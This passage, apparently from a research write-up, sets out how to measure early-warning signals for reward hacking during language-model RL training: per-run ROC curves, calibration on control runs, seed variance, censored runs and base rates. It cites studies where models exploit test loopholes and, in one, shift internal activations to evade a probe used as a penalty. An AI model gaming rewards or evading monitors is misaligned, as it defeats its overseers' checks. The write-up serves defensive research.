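| Different task | Often only the starting model | Fixed thresholds on length or KL divergence |
| Large honest gains | A fast rise in reward | Reward, reward variance, entropy and KL divergence |

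The last column is inferred from how the signals work, not measured. The hardest control for most signals would combine two of these rows, in a run where the loophole is open but the model never uses it and its honest performance improves quickly. For a signal designed to detect hacking directly, the easiest control is usually a run on a different task.

Pooling the four kinds hides these differences. Suppose an alarm goes off in 5% of closed-loophole runs, 30% of unused-loophole runs, 50% of honest-gain runs and none of the runs on a different task. With equal numbers of each kind, the pooled false-alarm rate is about 21%. If 14 of 20 controls come from a different task and two come from each of the other kinds, the expected rate is 8.5%, although the alarm hasn't changed. A report should give a separate rate for each kind and the number of runs behind it.

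### One point per run

To build the ROC curve of an early-warning signal from whole runs, one takes four steps:

1. In each control run, find the highest value that the signal reached at any step. (For a signal that is supposed to fall, such as entropy, use the lowest.)
2. In each hacking run, find the highest value that it reached before onset.
3. Choose a threshold. The share of control runs whose highest value reaches it is the false-alarm rate, and the share of hacking runs is the detection rate.
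4. Repeat for other thresholds, from strict to loose, and plot each pair of rates.

If the alarm rule requires three steps in a row above the threshold, the highest value becomes the highest level that the signal stayed at or above for three consecutive steps.

Counting steps instead of runs makes the false alarm rate look much lower. Suppose 20 control runs last 400 steps each, and in four of them the signal stays above the threshold for 50 steps. The signal is then above the threshold for 200 of 8,000 steps, or 2.5%, but a team would have had to deal with an alarm in 20% of its healthy runs.

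The table below describes a hypothetical test of one signal at five thresholds, using 20 hacking runs and 20 control runs. The last column counts only alarms that came at least 50 steps before onset.

| Threshold | Control runs with an alarm | Hacking runs warned | Warned at least 50 steps early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0 (0%) | 8 (40%) | 2 (10%) |
| Strict | 1 (5%) | 13 (65%) | 5 (25%) |
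| Middle | 4 (20%) | 18 (90%) | 11 (55%) |
| Loose | 9 (45%) | 19 (95%) | 16 (80%) |
| Always on | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 19 (95%) |

At the middle threshold, the alarm warns of hacking in 18 of 20 runs, a detection rate of 90%. If the team needs 50 steps to act, only 11 of those warnings come early enough, and the detection rate falls to 55%. The false-alarm rate is 20% in both cases, because control runs have no hacking onset from which to measure lead time. The same alarm can therefore be reported as having 90% or 55% detection at 20% false alarms, depending on whether the 50-step lead time is required.

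Even the alarm that is always on misses one run under the 50-step requirement, because hacking began at step 40 in that run. With a lead requirement, the top of the ROC curve can therefore be below 100%.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hacking run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means every hacking run scores above every control run.

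Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.91 when any warning counts and 0.72 when only warnings of at least 50 steps count. Most people would call the first figure very good and the second mediocre.

The ordinary AUROC doesn't measure how early a signal rises because it uses only the order of the scores. A signal that rose one step before onset in every hacking run and stayed flat in every control would have an AUROC of 1. A signal that rose 100 steps before onset would have the same AUROC, even though only this earlier warning would be useful for stopping a run.

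A better summary for a team that knows how much time it needs is to fix the false-alarm rate and plot detection against the required lead. At the middle threshold, the hypothetical signal might give:

| Required lead (steps) | 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking runs warned in time | 18 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 75% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

This plot also needs a baseline. Suppose an alarm ignores the data and goes off at step 1 in a random 20% of runs. Its false-alarm rate would then match the signal's, at 20%. If nearly all onsets come after step 101, the random alarm also warns of about 20% of hacking runs at least 100 steps early. The signal warns of only 15% that early, so it does no better than the random alarm. The signal stops being useful for warnings somewhere between 75 and 100 steps ahead.

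Differences in run length can also distort AUROC when each run is scored by its highest reading. Suppose the signal is pure noise, with independent readings at each step, hacking begins at step 150, and control runs last 400 steps. One hacking run then has 150 readings before hacking begins, and one control has 400. Each of these 550 readings is equally likely to be the highest, so the hacking run has the higher score with probability 150/550, or 27%. The AUROC would therefore be 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the signal drifted upward in every run, the AUROC would be even lower, because the controls have more time to drift.

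One remedy is to give each control run a pretend onset, drawn from the onsets of hacking runs with the same recipe, and to score only the steps before it. This makes the comparison fair, but a team still needs the false-alarm rate over the full run for planning. The opposite mistake is to include the steps after onset when scoring hacking runs. The AUROC then measures how well the signal detects hacking already in progress.

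### Hundreds of chances to be wrong

An alarm that checks a signal at every step has a chance to go wrong at every step. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% at each of 400 independent steps, the chance of at least one during the run is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^400 ≈ 33%

An alarm with a 0.1% chance of going off wrongly at each step would do so in a third of healthy runs of 400 steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, the chance of a false alarm rises to 63%. If a team watches ten independent signals for 400 steps and reacts to any of them, it is about 98%. To keep the chance at 5% per run with one signal and 400 steps, the chance at each step has to be about 0.013%.

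The same arithmetic applies to monitors that check less often. The reasoning monitor of Wang and colleagues checks 16 steps of each run. If such a monitor wrongly flagged a healthy step 2% of the time, it would flag at least one step in about 28% of healthy runs. Their monitor also required support from later steps, which should lower that figure.

Readings from neighbouring steps are not independent, which can greatly change the false-alarm rate. Suppose the signal is still above the threshold 0.1% of the time, but in bursts of ten steps. Over 400 steps, a run averages 0.4 alarm steps, or 0.04 bursts. About 4% of runs would then have a false alarm, compared with 33% if the steps were independent. For a CUSUM alarm, correlation instead makes false alarms more frequent.

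The same per-step false-alarm rate can therefore correspond to false alarms in 4% of runs or in 33%, and in real training the per-step rate may also change during a run. Converting it reliably to a per-run rate requires knowing how the readings depend on each other, so it is easier to count the runs that raise a false alarm.

### Calibrating on whole control runs

Calibrating an alarm means setting its threshold so that it goes off at a chosen rate when nothing is wrong. The evaluator applies the full alarm procedure to each control run, including any smoothing and any rule about consecutive steps, and records the run's highest value. The evaluator then sorts these values and sets the threshold near the top of the list.

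Suppose ten control runs reached these highest values of KL divergence:

0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.19

With the threshold at 0.12, one of the ten control runs sets off the alarm. The threshold was chosen to fit these runs, so 10% is too low an estimate of the false-alarm rate for new runs. If a new control run comes from the same process, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the sorted list of highest values. The chance that it takes one of the top two, and so exceeds 0.12, is 2/11, or 18%.

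If the threshold is the k-th highest value among n control runs, a new control run will exceed it with probability k/(n + 1). With 20 control runs, even a threshold at the highest value has a 1/21, or about 5%, chance of being exceeded. Reaching 1% this way takes 99 control runs. These probabilities are averages over all possible sets of control runs, so the true rate for any one threshold may be higher or lower.

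The calculation holds only if the new run resembles the calibration runs. A threshold set on closed-loophole controls may not keep the same false-alarm rate on a run with large honest gains. The rate also rises with run length. If a threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate over 230 steps and false alarms are equally likely at any time, the rate over 1,000 steps is about 20%.

The team has to make any other improvements to the alarm before the final count. If it uses some control runs to estimate the signal's normal level at each step, it should set the threshold on a second group of control runs and measure the false-alarm rate on a third. With 20 controls in total, each group is very small.

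Monitors built on language models can give different answers about the same log. When Wang and colleagues repeated their reasoning monitor on four runs, the onset step it chose had an average variance of about 27,000, or a standard deviation of about 160 steps. For their best detection agent, the variance was 62, or a standard deviation of about eight steps. They averaged the onsets from the repetitions that raised an alert and separately recorded those that did not. If a team runs a monitor five times on each real run and reacts to any alert, it has to do the same on its controls, because a false-alarm rate from single readings would be too low.

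### Telling bad policies from trusted ones

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) introduced an early benchmark for this kind of detection in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained neural networks of different sizes to control cars in simulated traffic or set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, with rewards that only partly matched the real goal. In one traffic task, the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars and the true goal was a short commute. Small networks merged their cars onto the highway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their cars before the merge, which let the many cars on the highway drive faster but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

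Because such shifts were often abrupt, Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could notice when the true reward starts to drop while raising few false positives. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, simplifies this question. It contains trained policies, meaning finished networks with fixed behaviour. One author labelled these acceptable or problematic based on their true reward, and the team excluded ambiguous ones. The detector compares each policy with a trusted one, a small or medium network with acceptable behaviour, and scores it by how differently it would act in the same situations.

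Their three detectors measured that difference in slightly different ways. Two averaged it over the steps of a simulation, using either of two standard distances between probability distributions (Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger), and one took its range. The AUROC scores were:

| Task | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals misweighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
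| Merging, speed monitored only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed replaces commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals misweighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and no detector was best on all five. Picking the best detector for each task after seeing the results would give scores from 71% to 89%, but a team facing a new task wouldn't know which to pick. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies also make only 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair moves the AUROC by almost five points.

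Pan and colleagues also report the highest F-1 score that each detector could reach at any threshold. F-1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged policies that really are problematic. It is a poor guide to false alarms because a detector that flags every policy can still score well. On the merging task with misweighted goals, all three detectors reached 0.824. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, since it would catch all seven problematic ones and be right 70% of the time. The range detector's scores on the second and fourth tasks also match the score from flagging everything.

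The benchmark scores each policy only once, after training. An AUROC of 88.1% on the epidemic task shows that the detector could usually rank a bad policy above a good one, but not whether the same distance would have risen during training before the true reward fell.

Distance from a trusted policy also measures difference, and a better policy can differ from it as much as a worse one. In another of their environments, the Atari game *Riverraid*, larger networks steered better and survived longer, which raised both the proxy reward and the true reward. Polynomaly didn't include that game, but a detector that compared those networks with a small trusted one might well have flagged them even though they played better.

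### Forecasting which exploits will emerge

EleutherAI tested a signal that is supposed to move while hacks are still too rare to observe. Its method, importance sampling, estimates the probability of a rare event by making the event more common and then correcting for having done so. In this case, the researchers wrote the first few words of the model's reasoning for it, chose words that tend to lead to an exploit, and let the model continue. They then weighted each successful exploit by how likely the model was to have begun that way unaided:

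estimate = average of [1 if the attempt exploits, otherwise 0] × (probability of the opening under the model ÷ probability of the opening under its source)

For example, if the model is 10,000 times less likely than the source to produce a given opening, and 4% of attempts that start with that opening end in an exploit, the estimate from that opening is 0.04 ÷ 10,000, or four in a million.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the openings. To get natural ones, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning left out, had the copy write its own reasoning, and used the first words as openings. Because the copy was not trained directly on reasoning, its reasoning stayed close to the original model's.

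The absolute estimates were poor. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in ten thousand. At checkpoint 76, it estimated 1.4, which is impossible for a probability, when the true rate was 35%. EleutherAI therefore used the trend. For each type of exploit, it fitted a line through the early estimates against the logarithm of the checkpoint number and used the slope as a score to predict whether that type would later pass 10% of attempts.

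There were 16 predictions, with six positives and ten negatives. EleutherAI compared its method with three alternatives, using checkpoints up to about step 5 and then up to about step 14:

| Basis of the score | AUROC, to about step 5 | AUROC, to about step 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from a fine-tuned copy of the model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from a fine-tuned model of another family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
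| Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A perfect score from step 14 looks remarkable, since the overall exploit rate didn't pass 10% until somewhere between steps 44 and 76. That would be a lead of 30 to 62 steps. But these were steps of training by imitation, and the 16 predictions came from only three fine-tuned models. One learned from exploits, one from ordinary benchmark data and one from "misaligned" data. All six positives came from the model that trained on exploits, along with two negatives, the exploit types that it never used in more than 10% of attempts. The other eight negatives came from control models. (The write-up mentions two control models in one place and a single one in another, and eight is the number that one would supply, since the main analysis covered eight exploit types.)

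Much of the AUROC depends on those controls. Six positives and ten negatives make 60 pairs, and 48 of them compare the exploit-trained model with a control. A score that only separates the exploit-trained model from the controls, giving all eight of that model's exploit types the same value, would get those 48 pairs right and tie on the other 12. Ties count as half, so the total would be 54 of 60, or 0.90, which is the AUROC that the best method reached at the earlier cutoff. The method may have done more than this, but a method can reach 0.90 in this test without predicting which exploits will emerge.

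The perfect score at the later cutoff also requires all 12 pairs within the exploit-trained model to be ranked correctly, so the two types that stayed below 10% must have the two lowest slopes of the eight. A random ordering would achieve that one time in 28 (about 4%). This is some evidence of real forecasting, but it rests on two negatives and on the best of four methods.

EleutherAI makes much the same criticism, describing the task as too easy because it essentially required distinguishing a model trained to exploit from models that weren't. The control data differed from the exploit data in style, format and content, which probably made the gap between them unrealistically wide. Counted by run, the experiment has one hacking run and at most two controls, both from the different-task row of the table above. According to EleutherAI, the signal still needs to be tested on reinforcement-learning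 runs in which hacking and honest outcomes both arise from the same training distribution.

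## How many runs does a claim about lead time need?

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can begin reward hacking at very different times, so a lead time measured in one run may not hold in another. Deng and colleagues have the largest record of this variation, with 325 runs of 33 training recipes, where a recipe is a combination of model, prompt order, learning rate and number of rollouts. The runs produced more than 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

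### How much repeats differ

Eight recipes, all using the 4-billion-parameter model, had ten training runs each, with different seeds. To test how well five runs predict five others, each recipe's runs were split at random into two groups of five, and the gap between the groups' median onsets was averaged over 100 splits. The medians differed by 23.5% on average. The gap was 44.5% for the recipe that left the most hack-prone puzzles until last, and 8.8% for the one that began with the easiest puzzles.

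The low-learning-rate recipe, whose runs seem never to have reached a 50% hack rate, contributes a gap of zero. Without it, the average gap is 26.9%. If onset steps are roughly normally distributed, a gap of that size implies that the standard deviation of the onset step across single runs is about 45% of the typical onset. For a recipe that usually begins hacking near step 180, that is about 80 steps, twice the 40-step lead that Beigi and colleagues report for their probe.

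SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, came closer than five real runs did, with an average miss of 11.3%. It trains no language model. For each puzzle it stores three probabilities: that the model answers correctly, hacks, or does something else. Each simulated step works as follows:

1. It draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities.
2. It weights each outcome by its reward relative to the others for the same puzzle, as GRPO does.
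3. It shifts the probabilities accordingly, including those of other puzzles, so a rewarded hack on one puzzle can make hacks on others more likely.

The researchers fitted the size of these shifts to ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then started the simulator from the untrained larger model's behaviour and simulated each recipe 100 times.

SimHack has an advantage here because the median of 100 simulated runs is much less noisy than the median of five real ones. But some of its success is probably luck, because it missed by only 12.9% on average across the seven informative recipes. Someone who knew each recipe's true median would still miss the median of five real runs by about 19% on average (26.9% divided by √2, because only one of the two medians would be noisy). SimHack also did little better than five real runs at predicting early onsets, which matter most to a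 team deciding how long it can safely train. Its average loss in predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have begun hacking was 0.079, against 0.083 for five real runs, and it did worse on three of the seven recipes.

The seed can also determine whether a run hacks. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the run_tests() loophole, using ten seeds per condition. They counted a run as hacking when hacks outnumbered correct answers. All ten runs hacked on hard puzzles, but only six did on an easier set, and those six began about 70 steps later on average. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a similar split in ordinary pretraining, where models of the same size either solve a task reliably or fail at it entirely,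 depending on the seed.

Some quantities hardly vary between seeds even when others vary a lot. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. The spread in accuracy was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change tested, and it invalidated five conclusions already written down. Yet the average length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A precursor signal may likewise follow nearly the same curve in three runs where reward hacking begins 100 steps apart, so three matching curves are weak evidence that the lead time is stable.

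### Why the run is the sample

A single run produces tens of thousands of rollouts, but they all share one training history. If the model happens to find the hack at step 10 instead of step 60, everything that follows comes earlier too. Sampling more rollouts shows more precisely when hacking began in that run, but it gives no information about when the next run will start hacking.

With R runs, the uncertainty in the average lead has two parts:

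variance of average lead = (variance between runs + measurement variance within a run) ÷ R

Suppose lead times vary between runs with a standard deviation of 50 steps, and sampling noise adds an error of five steps to each. With five runs, the mean lead time has a standard error of 22.5 steps. Removing the sampling noise would lower it only to 22.4, while adding five more runs would lower it to 15.9.

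A bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by resampling the data. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend resampling whole runs, separately for each task. For a warning signal, the steps are:

1. Record the alarm step, the onset and the lead for each run.
2. Draw the same number of runs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Draw hacking runs and control runs separately, and keep each recipe separate.
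3. Recalculate the result, including any threshold that was tuned on these runs.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose ten runs have leads of 62, 48, 41, 37, 35, 30, 22, 15, −8 and −32 steps. The average is 25, and the bootstrap interval is roughly 8 to 40. The t-interval, which accounts for estimating the spread from a small sample, is 5 to 45. With this much spread, estimating the average lead to within 10 steps either way would take about 30 runs.

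The bootstrap range is too narrow here because ten runs rarely include the extremes, and the problem gets worse with fewer runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs and good with ten, but their ten runs each covered 26 Atari games. They consider the method less useful for a single task with few runs. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) notes that three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples, and treats the resulting ranges as descriptions of the data rather than confidence intervals.

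Fixing and publishing each run's seed does not help either because, as Agarwal and colleagues explain, the result might not hold with different seeds. The same seed may not even reproduce the same run, since GPU calculations can vary slightly between executions.

### What a few quiet control runs can rule out

The bootstrap is useless when no control run sets off the alarm. However often one resamples ten quiet runs, the false-alarm rate comes out as zero. An exact calculation works better. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that n independent control runs all stay quiet is (1 − f)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n quiet runs is the one that makes this chance 5%:

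f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Quiet control runs | False-alarm rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the "rule of three", which puts the upper 95% confidence limit at 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* prefers an expression that also works for other confidence levels. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to check how long the patients were followed. Similarly, 60 control runs of 200 steps with no warnings provide little evidence about runs of 2,000 steps.

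To show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a team needs 59 control runs if none of them sets off the alarm and 93 if one does.

Rejecting a bad alarm takes far fewer runs. An alarm that goes off in 30% of healthy runs has a 97% chance of going off at least once in ten controls. A sensible plan is therefore to start with about ten controls, discard the signals that fail, and use the remaining runs to test the rest.

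The same formula gives a lower limit on the detection rate. If an alarm precedes onset in five of five hacking runs, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%, and if it does so in ten of ten, the rate could be as low as 74%.

### Twenty signals and five seeds

If a useless alarm were equally likely to come before or after the onset of reward hacking, it would lead in all five runs with a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Five is the smallest number of runs that gets this probability below 5%. If the signal fails to lead in one run, eight runs are needed to stay below 5%, with the signal leading in the other seven.

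But hardly anyone tests one signal. If a training dashboard shows 20 useless signals and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one leads in all five seeds is:

1 − (31/32)^20 ≈ 47%

Someone who searches the dashboard and reports the best curve therefore has nearly a 50% chance of finding a perfect record by luck. In practice, many of these signals move together, which lowers that chance, but trying several thresholds, smoothing windows and onset rules for each signal raises it.

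The Bonferroni correction, which *Sampling and Curvature* applies to its comparisons, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 signals, each is tested at 0.05/20 = 0.25%, and a signal has to lead in nine of nine runs to pass. If each signal is tested at all 12 of the onset thresholds used by Wang and colleagues, there are 240 tests, and a signal has to lead in 13 of 13 runs. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap as much as these do.

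A team can instead choose the signal on five seeds and test it once on five new ones. This takes ten runs, about the same as the nine that the correction requires, and the second test also accounts for choices that nobody counted, such as a smoothing window picked by eye. It only works if the team fixes the signal and every rule before the new runs finish.

Wong and colleagues show how much a seed can matter to a detector. They trained a probe of the model's internal activations on outputs from three hacking runs, then trained the model again with the probe's verdict as a penalty. With the same three seeds, the model's activations did not shift to escape the probe. With seven new seeds they did, lowering the probe's score by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as with a probe trained on unrelated data (0.24). A test on the original three seeds alone would have missed this problem.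 The effect on a passive alarm would probably be smaller, because an alarm puts no such pressure on the model.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) is a good example of fixing the rule beforehand, though it forecasts when language models learn to copy repeated patterns in text, not reward hacking. It froze the constants in its forecast before measuring any of the held-out models. A low-compute version of the forecast, which uses one internal score measured after 0.36% of training, was right about all six models, with a median timing error of 12.8%.

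They also ran a placebo test, repeating the forecast with 200 randomly chosen attention heads (components that determine which earlier words a model draws on) in place of the one that was supposed to matter. The forecast error was 42.5% with the random heads, about the same as guessing, and 8.7% with the real precursor.

Placebos would be just as useful for reward hacking, because a useless signal often doesn't behave like a coin flip. If hacking tends to come late, a meaningless alarm might precede onset in 90% of runs, and it would then lead in five of five runs with a probability of 59%. A team could test for this by running its whole procedure on 200 random directions in the model's activations. If about six of them lead in all five seeds, the coin flip was a fair assumption. If 120 do, a perfect record is very weak evidence, and the team has to show that the signal's timing tracks each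 run's own onset, as in the comparison with shuffled seeds.

### Runs that end before hacking begins

A run that ends without hacking might have started hacking 50 steps later, or never. Statisticians call such a run censored, because the data give only a lower limit on when hacking would start.

Setting the missing onset to the last step of training, as Deng and colleagues do, makes the average onset depend on how long the runs lasted. Suppose ten runs last 400 steps. Six begin hacking, at steps 120, 150, 180, 210, 260 and 330, and four never do. With the four missing onsets set to 400, the average is 285. If those four runs had continued to step 800 without hacking, the average would be 445, even though the first 400 steps were the same. Dropping the four runs gives an average of 208, which describes only the runs that hacked. *Run2Survive* (2020), a method for predicting how long algorithms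 take, rejects both shortcuts because filling in a default value distorts the data and dropping censored cases wastes information.

Deng and colleagues compare medians, which depend less on when the clean runs end. In this example, the median is 295 whether they end at step 400 or 800. Once more than half of the runs are clean, however, the median is the length of training. Two such recipes look identical, even if one would have led to hacking at step 450 and the other never would. Such recipes are also easy to forecast. Both SimHack and the five real runs had zero error on the low-learning-rate recipe, which improved both averages.

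Setting the onset of a clean run to its last step would do more harm in a test of lead time. If an alarm goes off at step 100 of a clean 400-step run, the false alarm would count as a warning with a lead of 300 steps.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids inventing an onset. It uses each run for as long as that run provides information, then leaves it out of the count. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to logic-solving programs that researchers stopped before they had finished. At each step where hacking begins, one multiplies the share of runs still free of hacking by:

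1 − (runs that begin hacking at this step ÷ runs still training and not yet hacking just before it)

In the hypothetical example below, eight runs were meant to last 400 steps, but two of them crashed before they had begun hacking.

| Step | Event | Runs still at risk just before | Estimated share free of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One run begins hacking | 8 | 87.5% |
| 140 | One run begins hacking | 7 | 75% |
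| 150 | One run crashes | 6 | 75% |
| 200 | One run begins hacking | 5 | 60% |
| 230 | One run crashes | 4 | 60% |
| 260 | One run begins hacking | 3 | 40% |
| 400 | Two runs reach the end | 2 | 40% |

The share would have been 50% if the crashed runs had been counted as clean, and 33% if they had been dropped. The curve falls below one half at step 260, the estimated median onset.

The area under this curve up to a fixed step is the restricted mean survival time. It gives the average number of steps without hacking within that window, here 272 of the first 400. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to measure how long AI agents wait before ending a 20-step episode. If no run in a group hacks, the result equals the window's length, and *Sampling and Curvature* cautions that comparing another group with it only compares that group with the window's length.

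The same study of AI agents also fits a regression that could help to test precursor signals. Adapted to training, it would be:

log-odds that hacking begins at step t, if it has not yet begun = a(t) + b × (signal L steps earlier)

The term a(t) covers the effect of elapsed training time, and b measures what the signal adds. Every run contributes data until it hacks or ends, so clean runs count too. With only ten onsets, a(t) has to be a simple curve because the data can't support a separate value for each step.

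All these methods assume that a run's ending is unrelated to how close it was to hacking. A crash usually satisfies this assumption, but stopping a run because the alarm went off violates it, since with a good alarm the stopped runs would be exactly the ones about to hack. During a test, the team therefore has to let every run continue after the alarm.

Survival curves can also help separate runs that have not hacked yet from runs that never will. In *PhAIL* (2026), a robot benchmark, attempts that run out of time count as censored, and attempts that can never succeed make the curve level off. A flat stretch is informative only if the runs are long enough. Wong and colleagues extended their ten easy-puzzle runs from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change, which suggests that the four clean runs had settled into honest behaviour. Their learning rate shrank during training, so this evidence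 is good only if the rate in the extra steps was still high enough for the model to keep changing. If it was, those four runs can serve as controls in which the loophole was open but unused.

### What the runs cost

Sixty control runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, at about 49 GPU-hours each, take about 2,900 GPU-hours, a third of the computing time used for the whole SimHack dataset. Each run used four chips, so doing them one after another on four chips would take a month. The 299 runs needed to show a false-alarm rate below 1% would take about 14,700 GPU-hours. These totals apply to one recipe in one environment, and a different set of tasks needs its own controls.

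The compute and money needed vary widely with the set-up. Wong and colleagues trained a model of the same size in 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run on newer chips, so 60 controls would take 480 to 720 GPU-hours. At Prime Intellect's price of $0.64 for a short run of a small model, 60 controls would cost less than $40.

A team can save money by recording every candidate signal in every run, since most of the measurements cost far less than the runs. It can also use existing runs. Wong and colleagues trained ten seeds without the loophole in each of three environments: coding, medical advice and short biographies. An alarm that did not go off in any of these 30 runs would have a false-alarm rate below about 10%, at least for an equal mix of those tasks. Deng and colleagues plan to release their dataset, including the text of the rollouts, so others could calculate response length and reward variance.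 However, Deng and colleagues describe no runs with the loophole closed, so the dataset would supply many hacking runs and very few controls.

### Small models and simulators as substitutes

The 0.6-billion-parameter runs in Deng and colleagues' work took about 13 GPU-hours each, so 60 of them would take about 800. Small models are well suited to screening, because a signal that constantly raises false alarms in a small model's healthy runs is a poor candidate for a large model, although it could still work there. A low false-alarm rate in a small model is weaker evidence about a larger one, because KL divergence and entropy may have different typical levels there and the team has to set the threshold again. Twenty control runs without a false alarm at 4 billion parameters would add about 1,000 GPU-hours and would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 14%.

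SimHack's success across model sizes only partly supports this kind of screening. The way hacking spreads between puzzles carried over from the small model to the larger one, but that doesn't show whether entropy or a probe score behaves the same way in both.

The simulator also can't replace control runs. It tracks only whether answers are correct, hacks or neither, so it can produce a hack rate or average reward, but not entropy, KL divergence, response length or internal activations. Its 100 trajectories per recipe are not 100 independent runs, because all are based on the same ten real runs. Simulating 10,000 would make the curves smoother without correcting any error that comes from relying on those ten runs.

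Before simulating anything, Deng and colleagues also had to draw about a million rollouts from the untrained model, roughly as many as 20 full training runs generate. They treat this as a one-time step but don't report how much computing it took. After that, simulating another recipe takes almost no computing time.

A simulator is more useful for choosing which real runs to do. It ranked the eight recipes by onset more accurately than five real runs per recipe did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. A team could use its results to pick recipes whose onsets are far apart and to make the test runs long enough that few end before hacking begins. The simulated onsets could also help set the step for the fixed-step alarm that a precursor signal has to beat.

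## What does an alarm mean when hacking is rare?

How far to trust an alarm depends on its precision, the chance that hacking will occur in a run given that the alarm has gone off. Precision depends on the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, which is the chance of an alarm in a run where hacking will occur. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs in which hacking occurs. A team therefore can't work out precision from the detection and false-alarm rates alone, even if it measured them on many runs.

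### From detection rate to precision

Suppose an alarm has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and hacking occurs in 2% of runs. Of 1,000 runs, 20 involve hacking, and the alarm goes off in 18 of them. It also goes off in 49 of the 980 runs without hacking. So 18 of the 67 alarms are real, a precision of 27%.

With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the same calculation is:

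precision = (b × d) ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. The numerator is the share of runs that hack and set off the alarm, and the denominator adds the share that set it off without hacking. If half of all runs hack, this alarm's precision is 95%. If one run in 1,000 hacks, its precision is 1.8%, and the team investigates about 55 false alarms for each real one.

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds:

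odds of hacking after an alarm = odds before it × (d ÷ f)

The likelihood ratio, d ÷ f, is 18 here, so the alarm is 18 times as likely to go off in a hacking run as in a healthy one. At a base rate of 2%, the odds of hacking are 1 to 49 before the alarm and 18 to 49 after it. With this ratio, an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 1 in 19 runs involve hacking.

If 2% of runs hack and the alarm does not go off, the chance that a run is hacking falls to about 0.2%. This chance is low mostly because hacking was rare to begin with. If half of all runs hack, the chance is still 9.5% when the alarm does not go off.

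Tests with planted exploits overstate precision because researchers design them to produce hacking. Wang and colleagues found hacking in six of eight settings, and at that base rate the example alarm would have a precision of 98%. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, 12 of 36 were exploited, which would give a precision of 90%. Neither figure is a good estimate of precision in a setting where 2% of runs hack. Accuracy, the share of runs that the alarm classifies correctly, is also misleading at that base rate. An alarm that never goes off would classify about 98% of runs correctly, compared with about 95% for the example alarm.

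Computer security has the same problem with detecting break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log records and two break-ins a day. Each break-in affects ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to a break-in. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson also reviewed published results for several detectors. Some had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the rate he required.

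Axelsson also doubted that test results would carry over to real networks. In an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, while false-alarm rates barely changed. He suspected that false alarms stayed low because the evaluation varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. A test of reward-hacking alarms has the same weakness if it varies the exploits but takes all its control runs from one training recipe.

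### What is the base rate?

No developer appears to have published the share of production runs in which hacking takes over, which the formula requires. The published figures use other units, and most count other events.

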